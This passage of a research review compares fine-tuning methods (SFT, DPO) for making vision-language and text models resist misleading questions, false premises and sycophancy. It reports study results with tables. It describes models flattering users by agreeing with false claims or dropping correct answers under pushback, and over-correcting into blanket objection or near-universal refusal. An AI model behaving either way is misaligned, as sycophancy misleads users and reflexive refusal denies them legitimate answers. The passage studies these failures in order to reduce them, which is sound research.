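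Liu, Liang and colleagues then fine-tuned five models on up to 112,000 examples that GPT-4o had generated from photographs, with matching neutral and misleading questions. These examples cover objects, numbers, attributes, relations and text, so the results do not test transfer, but they do show how much the split can change the interpretation of a gain. The clearest case is VILA1.5-13B, whose overall accuracy on neutral questions hardly changed, from 68.3% to 68.6%, while its misleading rate fell from 62.3% to 45.0%.

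| VILA1.5-13B, by category | Neutral question right | Misleading question right, where neutral was right | Both right, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 73% → 73% | 41% → 70% | 30% → 52% |
| Number | 57% → 53% | 22% → 37% | 12% → 20% |
| Position | 49% → 59% | 17% → 33% | 8% → 20% |
| Characters and numbers in the image | 72% → 65% | 20% → 36% | 15% → 23% |

The raw gain on presence is about three times the gain on number. Where the model understood the picture, it is about twice as large, at 29 points compared with 15. These figures come from only 61 presence pairs and fewer than 50 number pairs. The 14-point difference is about one standard error, so the data are compatible with an equal improvement in the second step.

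The misleading rate can also fall without the model answering more pairs correctly. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's rate on position fell from 36% to 21% after training, but the number of pairs with both answers right went from 35 to 34. The model answered 55 of the 71 neutral questions correctly before training and only 43 afterwards. It may have started failing the neutral questions in pairs where it had already failed the misleading one. A test therefore needs to report results on both the neutral and the misleading questions.

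Liu, Liang and colleagues trained the same small base model on different datasets. Its misleading rate was 57.6% after training on LLaVA's ordinary instructions, 58.9% after LRV-Instruction and 36.9% after the new paired data. LRV-Instruction has many false claims about absent objects, so a model that learned either general checking or a type-bound response from it should have improved at least on the presence questions. The misleading rate on those was 53%, no better than the 50% after LLaVA's instructions. This hints at a template-bound response, but the percentages imply only 22 presence pairs. Liu, Liang and colleagues think LRV-Instruction worked less well because it lacks fine detail, such as text and numbers, and because its false instructions have no matching true ones.

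They also found that LLaVA-1.6's question tokens attended less to the image in misleading questions than in neutral ones. This is a correlation, and having LLaVA-1.6-7B extract details from the image before answering lowered its misleading rate only slightly, from 34.2% to 33.2%. Adding detailed instructions to the prompt raised the rate to 40.1% overall and from 39% to 46% on numbers. Count scores on MAD-Bench similarly fell with prompting.

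### SFT and DPO on the same questions

Xiao and colleagues compared two methods of training InternVL-3.5-8B on FINER's data. They tried each method with false-premise questions alone and with a mix of false-premise and true-premise questions. The first four columns show paired accuracies on FINER-CompreCap.

| Training | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" questions | RePOPE | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
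| None | 74.2 | 71.9 | 49.8 | 25.5 | 91.5 | 68.0 |
| SFT, false premises only | 47.4 | 59.7 | 53.8 | 38.7 | 69.1 | 61.7 |
| SFT, both kinds | 37.5 | 49.5 | 55.2 | 18.9 | 92.2 | 63.3 |
| DPO, false premises only | 75.8 | 75.2 | 52.4 | 29.8 | 93.1 | 68.3 |
| DPO, both kinds | 76.5 | 78.3 | 64.1 | 36.1 | 93.1 | 68.3 |

SFT on false premises alone seems to have made the model answer "no" to nearly all simple questions about objects, where its accuracy fell by 22.4 points. But the same model gained 13.2 points on "what" questions, where a model that always objected would score zero. The untrained model had usually failed these pairs. If it failed mostly because it accepted the false attribute, a greater readiness to object could have raised the score even without better checking of the image.

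Adding true-premise questions to SFT restored the RePOPE score, so the model had largely stopped answering "no" to everything. It had not learned to check images in general, because its score on object questions fell to 37.5%, half the original value. The question format may have contributed to this drop. The model practices writing an answer during SFT but has to choose one in FINER's test, and its score on MMStar, which is also multiple-choice, fell too. However, its score on relation questions, which use the same format as the object questions, rose by 5.4 points. None of the four accounts explains this combination of results well.

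DPO on both kinds improved every column, which is evidence against the model having learned to answer "No" to everything. The version trained only on false premises gives stronger evidence. Every preferred answer to its direct training questions begins with "No", so the model could have lowered its loss just by saying "No" more often, yet its RePOPE score rose by 1.6 points.

The true-premise questions raised DPO's object score only slightly but its other scores much more. The gain on relations was 2.6 points without them and 14.3 with them. The model apparently benefited from learning when not to object, so its response must depend on the image to some extent. But because the training covered all four settings, these scores are as consistent with a set of responses tied to particular templates as with general checking.

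The loss functions suggest why DPO did less damage. SFT keeps raising the probability of the target answer, including its style and wording. In DPO, the strength of the push from each pair is proportional to

$$\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where the symbols are those of the DPO loss given earlier. This is 0.5 at the start of training. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls to 0.12 once the model's preference has grown by 20 over the reference model's, so pairs that the model already handles well have much less influence.

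DPO can still cause problems, as it produced a stubborn model on MM-SY and near-universal refusal on MoHoBench. FINER's preferred answers have to describe what the image shows, so training on them probably rewards a bare "no" less. The comparison covers only one base model, and different SFT settings might have done less harm.

### Text-only evidence on false premises

Three studies of text-only language models bear on whether a general tendency is possible. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, found the same gap between the facts a model can state and the facts it uses. GPT-3 said that tiger eggs are larger than chicken eggs, but when asked directly, it said that tigers do not lay eggs.

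Their dataset, FalseQA, contains 2,365 questions with false premises, each paired with a minimally edited version whose premise is true. They trained MACAW-11B, a question-answering model, to label false-premise questions as tricky and explain the error. In some runs they also added a few ordinary questions from another dataset, ARC-DA. The rates below for the true-premise versions are calculated from the published recall and accuracy.

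| Training of MACAW-11B | False premises detected | True partners wrongly labelled | ARC-DA questions wrongly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| 256 pairs | 81.3% | 22.9% | 23.9% |
| 256 pairs and ordinary questions | 72.1% | 16.3% | 1.8% |
| 1,187 pairs | 88.8% | 14.6% | 12.6% |
| 1,187 pairs and ordinary questions | 85.6% | 12.2% | 1.4% |

Such a large change from 256 pairs suggests that the training mostly affected the second step, because so few examples could hardly have taught the model the facts it needed. Hu and colleagues similarly conclude that the training activates knowledge the model already has.

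The last two columns show that measured over-correction depends on the choice of control questions. With the full training set, adding ordinary questions nearly eliminated over-correction on ARC-DA but reduced it only from 14.6% to 12.2% on the matched partners. The model had probably learned to recognise ARC-DA's style of question. General benchmarks such as MMStar could likewise miss over-correction in vision-language models.

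FalseQA's training data include all eight of its error types, so it does not test a held-out type. Its questions also differ from those about images. "How many eyes does the sun have?" is odd in any context, and a model could learn to object to odd questions. "What are the three girls doing?" is a normal question, and its premise can be shown to be false only by checking the picture.

### Text-only evidence on sycophancy

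Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested a greater change of subject. They fine-tuned Flan-PaLM models on true and false claims about language, such as whether a sentence expresses positive sentiment. In each prompt, a user agreed or disagreed with the claim at random, so the user's opinion did not indicate the right answer. They then tested the models on absurd sums that the user endorsed, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before this training, the models tended to agree with the user. Afterward, all but the smallest rejected nearly all the sums, although the added data contained no mathematics.

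This is encouraging for transfer, but part of the effect may depend on the training template, since improvements were largest on prompts that resembled it and smaller on prompts that looked different. All the sums were false, so a model that always disagreed would have scored perfectly. Wei and colleagues left out correct sums because the models could not reliably recognise them even without a user's opinion. As with training on pushback, the models could also succeed by ignoring the user's opinion.

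The training worked properly only when Wei and colleagues removed claims that the model misjudged when no user opinion was given. Otherwise, they argue, the model may learn to answer at random whenever a user gives an opinion. With images, this would mean asking a neutral question about each training image and dropping the images the model gets wrong. This filtering matters more with images because a model that correctly counts two girls in one picture may miscount them in the next, whereas its knowledge that tigers don't lay eggs doesn't depend on the picture.

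Training can also strengthen an unwanted general tendency. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a text-only model abandons a correct answer after the user disputes it. For OLMo-3-7B, the rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO, although the preference data contained no clear examples of this behaviour. In pairs where just one answer endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

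The cause seems to be which models wrote the answers. In about half the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gives in to users far more often, and the student apparently learned this difference from answers on unrelated subjects. Training on these pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers gave 0.6%. SFT on the preferred answers produced less than half the rise that DPO did. Removing up to 60,000 of the examples that seemed most responsible had little effect, which suggests that the signal was spread thinly through the data.

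DPO can therefore change a model's general readiness to agree without teaching it to check anything. This change could partly explain a gain on a held-out claim type, and a model that learns to reject false premises could still become more likely to give in to pushback. The risk may be smaller for the image methods. In Antidote, the same model writes both answers, and most of FINER's answers come from matching templates, so there is less difference between writers for the student to learn. But Blank and colleagues tested only text models with seven or eight billion parameters, so whether the effect occurs with images is unknown.
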